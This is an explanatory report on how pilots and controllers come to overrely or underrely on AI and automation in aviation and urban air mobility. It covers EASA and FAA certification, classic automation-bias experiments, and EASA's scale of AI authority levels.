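# Human Performance and Overreliance with AI in Aviation and Urban Air Mobility

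## AI in aviation, air taxis and the meaning of overreliance

Human performance in aviation is how well people do their tasks within a system, including how they notice and recover from errors. Pilots have worked with automation since the first autopilots a century ago, and air traffic controllers have done so for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer kind of automation. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines it broadly as technology that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. Overreliance means following such an output, or failing to check it, when it is wrong.

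The authorities that approve aircraft therefore have to judge the person as well as the equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" does not by itself solve this problem. The problem is more pressing for air taxis, because their designers plan for one pilot, or none, in a highly automated aircraft flying low over a city.

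### Who approves what

This report refers throughout to three bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets international standards that its member states carry into their own law. It does not approve aircraft. EASA certifies aircraft types for the European Union, drafts rules, approves design and manufacturing organisations, and checks that national authorities apply the rules in the same way. The national authorities still license most pilots and airlines. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does nearly all of this itself and also runs air traffic control. According to the FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page, the agency has finished updating its rules for powered-lift aircraft, which rise like a helicopter and cruise on a wing.

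A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which is the aviation authority's finding that the design meets the safety requirements. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues at NASA, outlines the American process. The manufacturer and the FAA first negotiate a certification basis, the list of requirements for that particular aircraft. The manufacturer then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that each system, and finally the whole aircraft, complies. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before certification is complete.

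Two of the general requirements directly concern people. Section 1309 of the rules for large aeroplanes limits how often equipment may fail in ways that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and requires the manufacturer to alert the crew to such failures. Section 1302, on controls and displays, requires that equipment behave predictably, that the crew be able to intervene and that, as far as practicable, a competent crew be able to manage its own errors. To meet section 1309, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, listing how each function can fail, how severe each failure would be and what they expect the crew to do about it. The severity determines how rigorous the development work must be, on a scale of design assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, down to E. Neogi and colleagues point out that this whole approach assumes the aircraft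 is a tool used by a responsible pilot.

An aircraft needs more than a type certificate before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer also needs approval to produce the aircraft, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, the company that flies it needs an operating certificate, and the pilot, if there is one, needs the right licence.

### Why a trained function is different

In conventional software, a programmer writes the logic, such as a rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An inspector can find the written requirement for that rule, the code that implements it and the test that checked it. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as the foundation of software certification.

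Machine learning replaces part of that logic with training. To build software that recognises obstacles on a landing pad, for example, engineers collect and label many images, then run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down what an obstacle looks like, so an inspector has no line of code to trace back to a requirement. According to EASA's conference paper, the behaviour of a machine-learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. An authority has to examine the data as well as the program.

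The function can therefore be wrong while every component works. A camera can deliver a sharp picture and a computer can run the model exactly as installed, but the answer is false because the picture differs from the training images in some way that matters. Conventional software can also go wrong with all its parts intact if somebody wrote a bad requirement, but a reviewer can read the requirement and object to it. A flaw in a trained model may show only when an unusual picture arrives. The pilot may then get no alert, because the alerts that section 1309 requires depend on detecting a failure and no component has failed.

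Developers have partial answers. Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of the Swiss company Daedalean, told Scerri that his engineers check the trained algorithm against a separate set of data and then lock it so that it does not change in flight. He called the result deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Locking the algorithm keeps the aircraft from altering its own behaviour, but the output may still be wrong for an input the engineers never collected. High average accuracy does not rule this out, because errors may be concentrated in rare weather or when sensors are degraded. Applicants therefore have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, and find out how it behaves near the limits of those conditions.

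### Where AI stands in 2026

The clearest example of an approved product is used on the ground, in airport security. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that its software, which searches scanner images of bags for prohibited items, had been certified by the European Civil Aviation Conference, a body that evaluates airport security equipment. The company says airports can use it in an "image on alarm only" arrangement, in which the screener sees a bag's image only when the software raises an alarm. If the software misses a prohibited item and raises no alarm, the screener never sees the image.

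In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. The nearest candidates were two Daedalean camera systems that detect other air traffic and alert the pilot, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. AIN (2025), in an article friendly to the company, reported that both were in certification with the FAA and EASA at design assurance level C, the middle of the scale. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. This secondhand forecast does not show whether a system was certified, and AOPA's statement may no longer hold.

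Trials are much more common. Dassault Aviation (2026) has flown two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, a military test outside civil certification. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes two trials in the United States. Reliable Robotics flew an automated Cessna Caravan at Albuquerque, New Mexico, with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot on board, and Elroy Air flew an uncrewed cargo aircraft in Louisiana in late August. The US flights test automation in general. An aircraft described as "autonomous" in a press release may fly on conventional code without machine learning.

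The European rules written specially for AI are still proposals. EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and a draft third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper, on 3 June 2026, but neither is binding yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period on the proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would follow. For early projects, EASA has used special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the existing rules do not adequately cover.

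### Urban air mobility

Urban air mobility means short passenger or cargo flights in and around cities. Most plans use eVTOL aircraft, electric machines that take off and land vertically from small sites called vertiports. A typical design has several rotors for lift and a wing for cruising, although some smaller types have only rotors. Neogi and colleagues noted in 2025 that all the eVTOL concepts proposed at the time used indirect flight control, in which the pilot commands a movement and computers work out what each rotor and control surface must do.

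AIN reported that nobody sold an air-taxi ticket in the United States in 2026 and that no eVTOL aircraft held an FAA type certificate as of 1 December. Uber had once expected services in 2023, according to the same report. The FAA's pilot programme lets manufacturers fly real missions before certification, in eight projects across 28 states. Joby Aviation, a Californian developer, is in the fifth and last stage of FAA certification, as Gulf News' *Dubai airport to Marina in under 10 minutes* reported in November, but the FAA's own test flights with the aircraft are still to come. Joby and its competitor Archer now aim to carry their first American passengers in 2027, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Archer had yet to fly a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight. The Brazilian developer Eve is further behind, with the first flight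 of an aircraft built to certification standard expected in the second half of 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Eve’s Air Taxi Clears 91% of Test Points* (2026).

Dubai may be the first place with a Joby air taxi service. Its authorities have certified two vertiports, one near the international airport and one at Dubai Marina. Christou (2026), in *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, reports a planned start with two aircraft. Browning (2026), in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, adds that flights still depend on the aircraft and the remaining operational approvals.

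China has gone furthest in certifying air taxis. EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with no pilot on board, holds Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates, and the companies that run it at Guangzhou and Hefei hold operating certificates. EHang (2026) reports 17 months of trial operations at the two sites. Public ticket sales still need a final approval, which has been delayed. According to 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, EHang's chief executive blamed the delay on a general tightening after a piloted light aircraft crashed in June, speaking on the company's earnings call. At the end of November, the investor site *EHang Aktie* (2026) still described regular paid service as delayed.

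### The landing adviser

An invented example can help separate the terms. An air taxi with a single pilot and four passengers approaches a rooftop vertiport that has one pad. A camera under the aircraft feeds a landing adviser, a machine-learning system trained on images of pads, some empty and some with people or equipment on them. The adviser shows either CLEAR or BLOCKED on the pilot's display. It does not steer, which places it towards the lower end of EASA's scale of AI levels. Under the written procedure, the pilot must inspect the pad herself at 150 feet, through the window and on the camera picture, and then either land or break off the approach and climb away.

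This evening a ground worker has left a grey trolley near the edge of the grey pad. The sun is low, the trolley's shadow runs along a painted line, and the training images contained almost nothing like this scene. The adviser shows CLEAR. The camera and computer are working normally, and no warning light comes on. Someone who studied the camera picture for two or three seconds could see the trolley.

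Such an evening would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that something blocks the pad on one approach in 200 and that the adviser misses one blockage in 50. The adviser would then show a false CLEAR once in 10,000 approaches. A pilot who makes 20 approaches a day on 200 days a year would see one about every two and a half years, with thousands of correct marks in between.

Whether she relies on the adviser too much or too little depends on the mark, the true state of the pad and what she does:

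| Pad | Adviser's mark | Pilot follows the mark | Pilot rejects the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | CLEAR | Lands: appropriate reliance | Breaks off: underreliance |
| Blocked | BLOCKED | Breaks off: appropriate reliance | Lands on the obstacle: underreliance |
| Blocked | CLEAR | Lands on the obstacle: overreliance | Breaks off: appropriate reliance |
| Clear | BLOCKED | Breaks off needlessly: overreliance | Lands: appropriate reliance |

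Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. It can be as dangerous as overreliance, as the second row shows. A pilot who has seen several false BLOCKED marks may dismiss the true one. Overreliance can also be fairly harmless, as in the last row, where it leads to a second approach and uses some battery charge. The section on measurement covers how researchers turn these outcomes into rates.

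The table records what the pilot did but not why. One possible reason is complacency, which means that she monitors the adviser less closely than the task requires. At 150 feet, for example, she might only glance when the procedure calls for an inspection. She can be complacent for years without overrelying, because overreliance requires a wrong output and the adviser is nearly always right. Another possible reason is automation bias, which means that she uses the adviser's mark as evidence in place of her own search. When the mark reads CLEAR, she sees no need to check the picture. Automation bias also covers omissions. If a person walks onto the pad after the mark has appeared and the adviser gives no new alert, a pilot with this bias assumes that nothing has changed.

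Workload, the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the person can give, could lead to the same landing without either of these. In a gusty crosswind, with a radio call to answer and the battery running down, she may know that she should inspect the pad but have no attention left to do it. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and it can fail at any of these stages. She might miss the grey shape, mistake it for a painted marking, or recognise it as a trolley but misjudge whether the rotors will clear it.

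None of these terms implies blame. A pilot who inspects the pad as the procedure requires, is dazzled by the sun and then accepts the mark has overrelied by definition, but she has not been complacent. Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, a well-known early report on dividing work between people and machines, describes humans as poor *passive* monitors, although it is often cited for the claim that they monitor badly in general. Some of the weakness may therefore lie in the displays and tasks that designers give them. An investigator could establish from the flight data alone that the pilot who landed on the trolley overrelied. To explain why, the investigator would also need to know where she was looking in the last seconds and what else she had to do.

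## How overreliance develops in pilots and controllers

The pilot who landed on the trolley had seen thousands of correct marks before the false one, and nothing bad had ever happened when she only glanced at the pad. Researchers have studied such failures since the 1980s, mostly with flight simulators and simplified flying tasks on desktop computers. They have found several causes that often act together, but it helps to consider each one separately because a pilot who did not look at the pad needs different help from one who looked and could no longer judge what she saw.

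### Attention moves to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the experiment that much of the later research builds on. Forty people flew a basic flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

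After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were far worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. This was true even when the constant reliability was low, so trust earned by a good record cannot be the whole explanation. The variation itself seems to have kept people monitoring the automation.

Participants whose only task was to watch the systems detected the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability varied or stayed constant. Detection suffered only when participants also had to steer and manage fuel.

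Flight Safety Foundation (1989), an industry safety body, wrote of the "inherent limitations of humans in monitoring automated systems" and called watching for rare deviations in a modern cockpit a classic vigilance task. If the limitation were simply inherent, people in the experiment who had nothing else to do should have missed failures too. The Fitts report's narrower claim, that people are poor passive monitors, fits the result better. But half an hour at a desk is very different from a night flight over the ocean, and Flight Safety Foundation was also considering fatigue and disturbed body clocks. The experiment does not show how a lone monitor would perform after six hours.

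### The output replaces the search

In the Parasuraman experiment, people missed what the machine had missed. An aid can also give false information, which the person must decide whether to believe. Skitka tested both situations in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, and added a comparison group with no aid.

Eighty undergraduates each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which action to take. Over eight trials, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted on another six. Skitka had told the aided students beforehand that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

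| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no aid to follow |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed about 41% of the unannounced events and the unaided students about 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average she reports works out to 59%.) These rates measure attention, because she counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. The aided students erred more often when the directives were wrong. They followed nearly two thirds of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, although the contradicting gauge or map was on the same screen.

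The last row shows that users still handled five more events correctly per hundred with the aid, because it helped so much on the ordinary ones. Anyone who judged the aid by total score would have approved it and missed the cluster of errors on events where it was wrong.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They followed it anyway, so "they trusted it too much" is a poor summary of their behavior. Individual attitudes did matter somewhat. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. In Skitka's table, higher estimates of wrong directives also correlate with fewer errors, as one would expect, although she interprets this result the opposite way in the text.

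Skitka distinguishes two reasons people may follow a wrong directive from an automated aid. They may stop looking for other evidence once they have the directive, or they may see evidence that contradicts it but give the aid more weight. Enlarging the camera picture of the landing pad could help a pilot who had stopped looking, but it would do little for one who saw a grey shape and decided that the adviser must be right.

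Professional pilots also over-rely on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of glass cockpits, which have computer screens in place of most dials, in simulated flights where the automation could miss an event or mislead them. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The team found this pattern only afterwards, and the causation may run in either direction, since pilots who habitually check may well describe themselves as accountable.

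In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. The pairs only roughly imitated an airline crew, since the co-pilots were busy with multiplication problems and only the pilot could press the buttons. Still, the finding casts some doubt on treating a second crew member as a full independent check.

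### Losing track of the situation

The more work an aid does, the less reason its user has to build their own picture of the situation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) examined this across 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more at each stage.

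Across 18 experiments on different tasks, higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. People using more automation performed worse when it failed and had lower situation awareness. These problems appeared most often once the system went from analysing information to selecting an action. Because the tasks differed, this boundary is a pattern across studies rather than a measured threshold.

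The landing adviser is close to that boundary. The pilot has two options at 150 feet and CLEAR points to one of them, so in practice it works much like an instruction to land, although strictly it is only an analysis of the pad. If the system only outlined unusual objects in the camera picture, the pilot would have to work out what they were and whether the rotors would clear them, which would keep her involved but take time.

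Someone who has lost track may not know it. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots in the 1998 study described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The pilot in the example might sincerely tell an investigator that she had looked at the picture and the pad was empty. Her account would be weak evidence that she had looked at all, and it could lead the investigator to blame the camera.

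### Skills fade

All of these mechanisms can operate within a single flight, but skill decay takes months or years and weakens a person's ability to judge the system's output. For example, a pilot who no longer works out her own descent path has no estimate of her own to compare with the one on the screen.

The evidence that pilots lose skills through reliance on automation is stronger for cognitive skills than for the manual skills they have long worried about losing. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do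 next and recognising an instrument failure. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) likewise reported research in which pilots who relied heavily on automation could lose the critical thinking needed in unexpected situations.

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and a simulator session shows only how well they perform now, not how well they would have performed after a career with less automation. The pattern is still plausible, because most airline pilots land by hand from time to time but few routinely need to navigate in their heads. If the pattern holds for AI, the skills most at risk are the judgement skills people need to notice a wrong recommendation.

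Aviation professionals also worry that people's knowledge and abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks, even in part, according to an EASA (2025) survey on the ethics of AI. Respondents considered eight hypothetical uses of the technology. Their average acceptance was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and about two thirds rejected at least one of the uses. The results suggest that many professionals would be wary of an AI adviser in the early years, which makes underreliance a real possibility. These are opinions about hypothetical systems, not evidence that anyone's skills have declined.

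Neogi and colleagues argue that if pilots' skills decay too far, engineers may no longer be able to design systems that count on the pilot to remedy a failure.

### No time to check

A pilot can have the skill and intention to make a check and still skip it because something else is due first. If she delays a radio call, the controller calls again, but if she delays a look at the battery reading, usually nothing happens. Neogi and colleagues describe this asymmetry in their account of a Penn State University project on monitoring. When nothing is wrong, a day of missed checks has the same visible result as a day of careful ones.

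The Penn State team built a computer model of a drone service that made cookie deliveries, with 30 missions and 60 flights in a day. One drone had a degraded battery and would eventually take off without enough charge to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when each check took place. No arrangement caught the battery fault every time without false alarms. When other tasks increased, checks came too late to help.

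The model contained no people, so it can't be used to study boredom, trust or character, but it does isolate the effect of time pressure. The simulated agents had no tendency to become complacent, yet they still missed checks because the schedule left too little time to do them. A busy pilot could miss checks for the same reason, even while completely distrusting the landing adviser.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

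Accident reports and textbooks often group these causes under the word "complacency", which critics have challenged in two ways. Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that because nobody can look at everything, a sensible monitor decides how often to check each instrument by how quickly it changes, how often it fails and how serious a miss would be. Even an ideal monitor will rarely check a system that almost never fails, and so will miss some of its failures. A miss therefore does not show that a monitor was complacent unless there is evidence that she looked less often than the ideal monitor would have.

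In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds if nobody responded. Someone who checked the gauges once every 20 seconds would catch only half of these events, even if that was a sensible way to divide her time.

Dekker and Hollnagel argue in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a circular explanation. An investigator finds that a pilot missed something, concludes that she was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the miss. The term only renames the event, and no finding could disprove the explanation because every miss counts as evidence for it.

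These objections can be partly tested. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and penalized each departure from it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In an earlier experiment, people using automation with constant, high reliability had monitored less efficiently than this standard, which supports the idea that steady automation draws attention away from where it should be. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The paper concluded that complacency did not account for their poor overall performance.

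The aided students in Skitka's experiment probably looked at the gauges too little. If they had looked less in order to do something more useful, we would expect a gain elsewhere, but they tracked no better than the unaided students and found the work no easier. The unaided students also caught nearly all of the six events while doing everything else. Still, relying on the aid was hardly irrational for students in that position, since it raised their total score and they lost nothing by missing a gauge when they were working for course credit.

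Whether a pilot should check a reliable adviser depends on the stakes, as the landing adviser shows. On the figures used earlier, it shows a false CLEAR once in 10,000 approaches. If a proper inspection catches nine in ten of the obstacles behind those false marks, inspecting prevents a collision about once in 11,000 approaches. Suppose the three seconds spent on the picture also lead the pilot to miss an equally serious hazard, such as a crossing helicopter, once in 100,000 approaches. Inspecting is then about nine times as likely to save her as to harm her, even though the adviser is nearly always right. If heavy evening traffic raises the risk of looking down to one in 5,000, she would do better to keep her eyes outside.

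The rarity of failure alone therefore cannot justify skipping the check, but it does explain why skipping feels reasonable. A pilot who flies 4,000 approaches a year makes the three-second check 4,000 times and benefits from it less than once in two and a half years. An operator with 100 such pilots, however, would face about 40 false CLEAR marks a year, so it has a strong reason to want each inspection done.

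The critics are right about how people often use the word. Calling a pilot complacent after an accident adds nothing to the fact that she missed the trolley. The word becomes informative when someone has worked out beforehand how closely the task needs watching and then recorded where she looked. Evidence could then contradict the claim that she looked too little. If the claim holds, the reason is still open, and it may be that she adapted sensibly to years of correct marks or that the procedure left her no spare time.

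### From students to working crews

The numbers from these student experiments should not be applied directly to working pilots and controllers. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events, in little more than an hour. An approved aviation system would have to fail far less often, and its users would work with it for years. Rarer failures would probably make them slower to suspect one. However, professionals know what a normal reading looks like, have procedures that require checks, and have their own or other people's lives at stake. These influences work in opposite directions, and the experiments cannot show which is stronger.

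The 1998 study recorded the same types of error among pilots trained on modern cockpits, and Skitka concluded from a parallel NASA simulation with two-pilot crews that a second professional did not remove the bias either. That simulation had no single-pilot group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced the bias somewhat. The findings are harder to apply to air traffic controllers because the founding experiments used flying tasks. A controller watches many aircraft, talks to most of them and rarely has a single gauge that settles a question. Competition for attention should affect controllers as well, but this is inferred from studies of pilots and students.

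### AI advice that is sometimes wrong

A direct test of overreliance on AI would have licensed pilots or controllers work with a machine-learning adviser that is made to give wrong advice now and then, and count how often they follow that advice. Current research is still at the stage of building the assistants and trying them with professionals. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, describes prototypes in simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. One directs a startled single pilot to the instruments that matter, and another helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather closes an airport. The paper reports that design teams could apply its 165 requirements to such prototypes, which is useful to developers but does not measure how often a pilot would accept a bad diversion.

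The older findings are therefore predictions about AI. The one on attention should hold, since it depends on the automation being consistently reliable and on people having other tasks, not on how the software was built. The finding that people follow directives against visible evidence may understate the problem. Skitka's students could see that the aid was wrong by glancing at a gauge that was always right. A crew that receives a recommended airport, based on runway length, fuel, weather and passengers' connections, has no such gauge and would have to redo much of the work to check the recommendation.

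The Eurocontrol paper adds that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's calculations unless its designers also provide explanations. Without explanations, a pilot has little to go on except the system's past record, a situation similar to the 1993 experiment, in which the automation was steadily reliable. The paper also notes that the last comparable change, the arrival of glass cockpits, at first brought a series of accidents in which automation played a part.

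The paper describes an assistant for controllers in remote towers, who run an airport through cameras. The assistant takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. In the experiments with students and pilots, people overrelied by pressing a button or failing to respond to a reading. With this assistant, a controller who is looking at another screen in effect approves any action it can take without a veto.

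## How much authority the AI is given

The remote-tower assistant can carry out some actions unless the controller vetoes them, while the landing adviser only displays a word. EASA grades such differences with an AI level from 0 to 3, which it describes in most detail in Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, guidance published in March 2024. EASA defines authority there as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. To work out who holds it, EASA divides a task into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues used the same steps to compare their 18 experiments.

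### From Level 0 to Level 3B

| AI level | What the system does | Person's authority | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Not graded | Makes all decisions without it |
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information for a user | Full | Interprets, decides and acts |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between courses of action | Full | Makes the choice and has it carried out |
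| 2A, cooperation | Acts, and may decide, under the user's direction | Full | Directs, checks any decision, overrides any action |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently | Partial | Shares the tasks, can step in on any action |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts | Limited, upon alerting | Overrides when an alert shows that safety or security requires it |
| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts | Not applicable | Nothing during the operation |

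Level 0 does not appear in Issue 02, but EASA included it in its paper for the September 2026 conference. A system is no longer at Level 0 once a pilot or controller works with its output.

Level 1A systems sort, combine and predict information, while Level 1B systems also help the user choose what to do by suggesting one or more options. A single suggestion that the pilot can accept or change is enough for 1B. The landing adviser is close to the line, since CLEAR only describes the pad but works much like an instruction to land. It would clearly be 1B if the display read LAND. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so 1B is the safer classification.

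A system reaches Level 2 when it carries out decisions itself. EASA's example is a system that continues an automatic landing at decision height, where the crew must either land or climb away, while the pilot can still overrule it. A system that only carries out the pilot's decisions, such as setting up the aircraft for the approach, also counts as 2A.

At 2A, the designers fix in advance who does what, while at 2B the pilot and the system pursue a common goal and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA describes a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Because the system makes some decisions without approval at 2B, the pilot's authority is only partial, but she must still be able to intervene in any action.

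At Level 3A, the user can override the system only in selected cases, after an alert. EASA's example is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert comes in. At Level 3B, no user is involved.

Ordinary automation can switch between higher and lower modes during a flight, but an AI level never changes. It reflects the most the system can do, even if the system rarely does it. The scale in Issue 02 also covers only systems that contain machine learning. An aircraft that flies itself entirely on conventional code has no AI level, so the scale cannot rank air taxis by autonomy.

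EASA's scale measures what a person can overrule, but overreliance depends on what the person checks. The boundary where problems became most common in the 18 experiments corresponds to the step from level 1A to 1B, yet EASA rates the user's authority as full at 1A, 1B and 2A. A pilot using a 1B system can therefore lose the ability to judge a recommendation while still having full authority to reject it.

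### What the 2026 draft changes

Issue 02 names Level 3 but gives no guidance for it. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the framework to this level. EASA describes Level 3 as "advanced automation" and says it opens the way to operations in which the user is remote or absent. In Issue 02, EASA had already separated 3A from 3B by whether a user was in the loop, and said it would refine this boundary later.

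An air taxi whose pilot is on board but can overrule the system only after an alert is 3A, based on how much authority the system has. The description does not quite fit this case, because the pilot is neither remote nor absent.

Issue 03 also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and knowledge. Some systems that had no AI level under Issue 02 may therefore get one.

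### Grading EASA's own examples

The radio-frequency suggestion system uses speech recognition to pick out the frequency the controller gives and proposes it to the pilot, who must check it before the radio is tuned. EASA expects the system to reduce workload or help when the audio is poor, but also notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance. It classifies the system as Level 1B because the system proposes and the pilot decides.

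The pilot might then tune the radio by hand, or the system might enter the frequency once she accepts it. EASA says the two versions need different levels of assessment but classifies both as 1B. This is hard to reconcile with its description of 2A, which includes systems that automatically carry out a user's decision. In a note in Issue 02, EASA says that automatic action at Level 1 does not affect the classification, and perhaps it considers tuning a radio too minor to count. But if the system changed the frequency without waiting for the pilot, it would no longer be Level 1 on either reading.

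Daedalean's visual landing guidance system uses a forward-facing camera in clear daytime weather. It recognises the runway and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, sideways and vertically. It switches off its output when its estimated uncertainty is high or the image falls outside the conditions it was trained for. EASA grades it 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action. The pilot still flies the aircraft and decides whether to land.

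EASA expects that connecting this system to an autopilot would raise its level, "probably up to Level 2, or even higher", and that engineers would then have to consider failures more severe than "hazardous", the second-worst category. This could happen even with the same neural network, because a pilot may notice an error on the display before she moves the controls, while an error sent to the autopilot moves the aircraft first. The reports on the system discuss this connection, but the flight tests did not include it.

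EASA had no compelling real example of Level 2, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large airliners flown by a single pilot. In EASA's scenario, an aircraft descending towards Frankfurt loses its autopilot and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima can configure the aircraft, enter the route, talk to controllers and manage failures. It also uses cameras, eye tracking and other sensors to estimate whether the pilot is overloaded, tired or incapacitated, and adjusts its support. The pilot remains in command and can override it. EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B because it shares goals and tasks with the pilot, makes some decisions and can change the division of work during the flight.

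Proxima can detect when the pilot is incapacitated, which raises a question about that grade. If it could also finish the flight after the pilot collapsed, nobody would be supervising it. An AI level reflects the system's highest capability, so it would then be Level 3 on every flight, even though it would almost never use that capability.

Issue 02 also includes an experimental Boeing system that taxis the aircraft, and its grade is openly disputed. The system listens to the taxi instructions from ground control, reads them back over the radio and plans a route. Once the crew has confirmed the route, the system steers the aircraft and avoids obstacles. The pilot who would normally be steering monitors it, and the crew can disconnect it at any time. This looks like 2A, except that the system sends the readback without asking for approval. By EASA's definition, that is a decision made on the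 system's own authority, which points to 2B.

The Boeing case for 2A is that one or a few features of a higher level should not raise the whole system. But Issue 02 also says that a system takes the highest level it meets. EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into very small functions, since this can push the level too high, and a readback may be one of these. Still, a readback lets the controller catch a misheard instruction, so it is hardly trivial. EASA expects to settle such cases individually with each applicant. The level helps determine how much evidence the applicant must provide.

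### Tool or teammate

In Issue 02, EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The American regulator avoids such language. In 2024 the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* set out seven principles for bringing AI into aviation:

- work within the existing aviation safety system
- focus on assuring and improving safety
- avoid personification
- distinguish AI that is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service
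- proceed in small steps
- gain experience in lower-risk uses first
- use industry standards

Under the third principle, the FAA treats AI as an algorithm or computer, never as a person. It accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions and control parts of a flight, but says AI cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the methods crew members use to share information and check each other's work.

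One of the FAA's reasons is accountability. The agency argues that when a task passes from a person to a machine, responsibility moves to the machine's designer, who must specify which duties remain with people. Talking about the AI as a colleague can make it seem to carry some of that responsibility, which it cannot do.

The other reason is that a pilot who thinks of the system as a person may expect it to fail as a person would, for example by hesitating or sounding unsure. But a model trained on images can display a wrong answer exactly as it displays a right one, as the landing adviser did. The FAA wants pilots to learn the system's actual modes and malfunctions, and it avoids speaking of trust in AI. EASA, by contrast, lists enabling users' trust among the challenges its guidance must meet.

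The two agencies differ most on Proxima. The FAA says that a system containing AI is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". EASA lists argumentation and negotiation among Proxima's conversational abilities and intends Proxima to provide crew resource management comparable to that of a multi-person crew.

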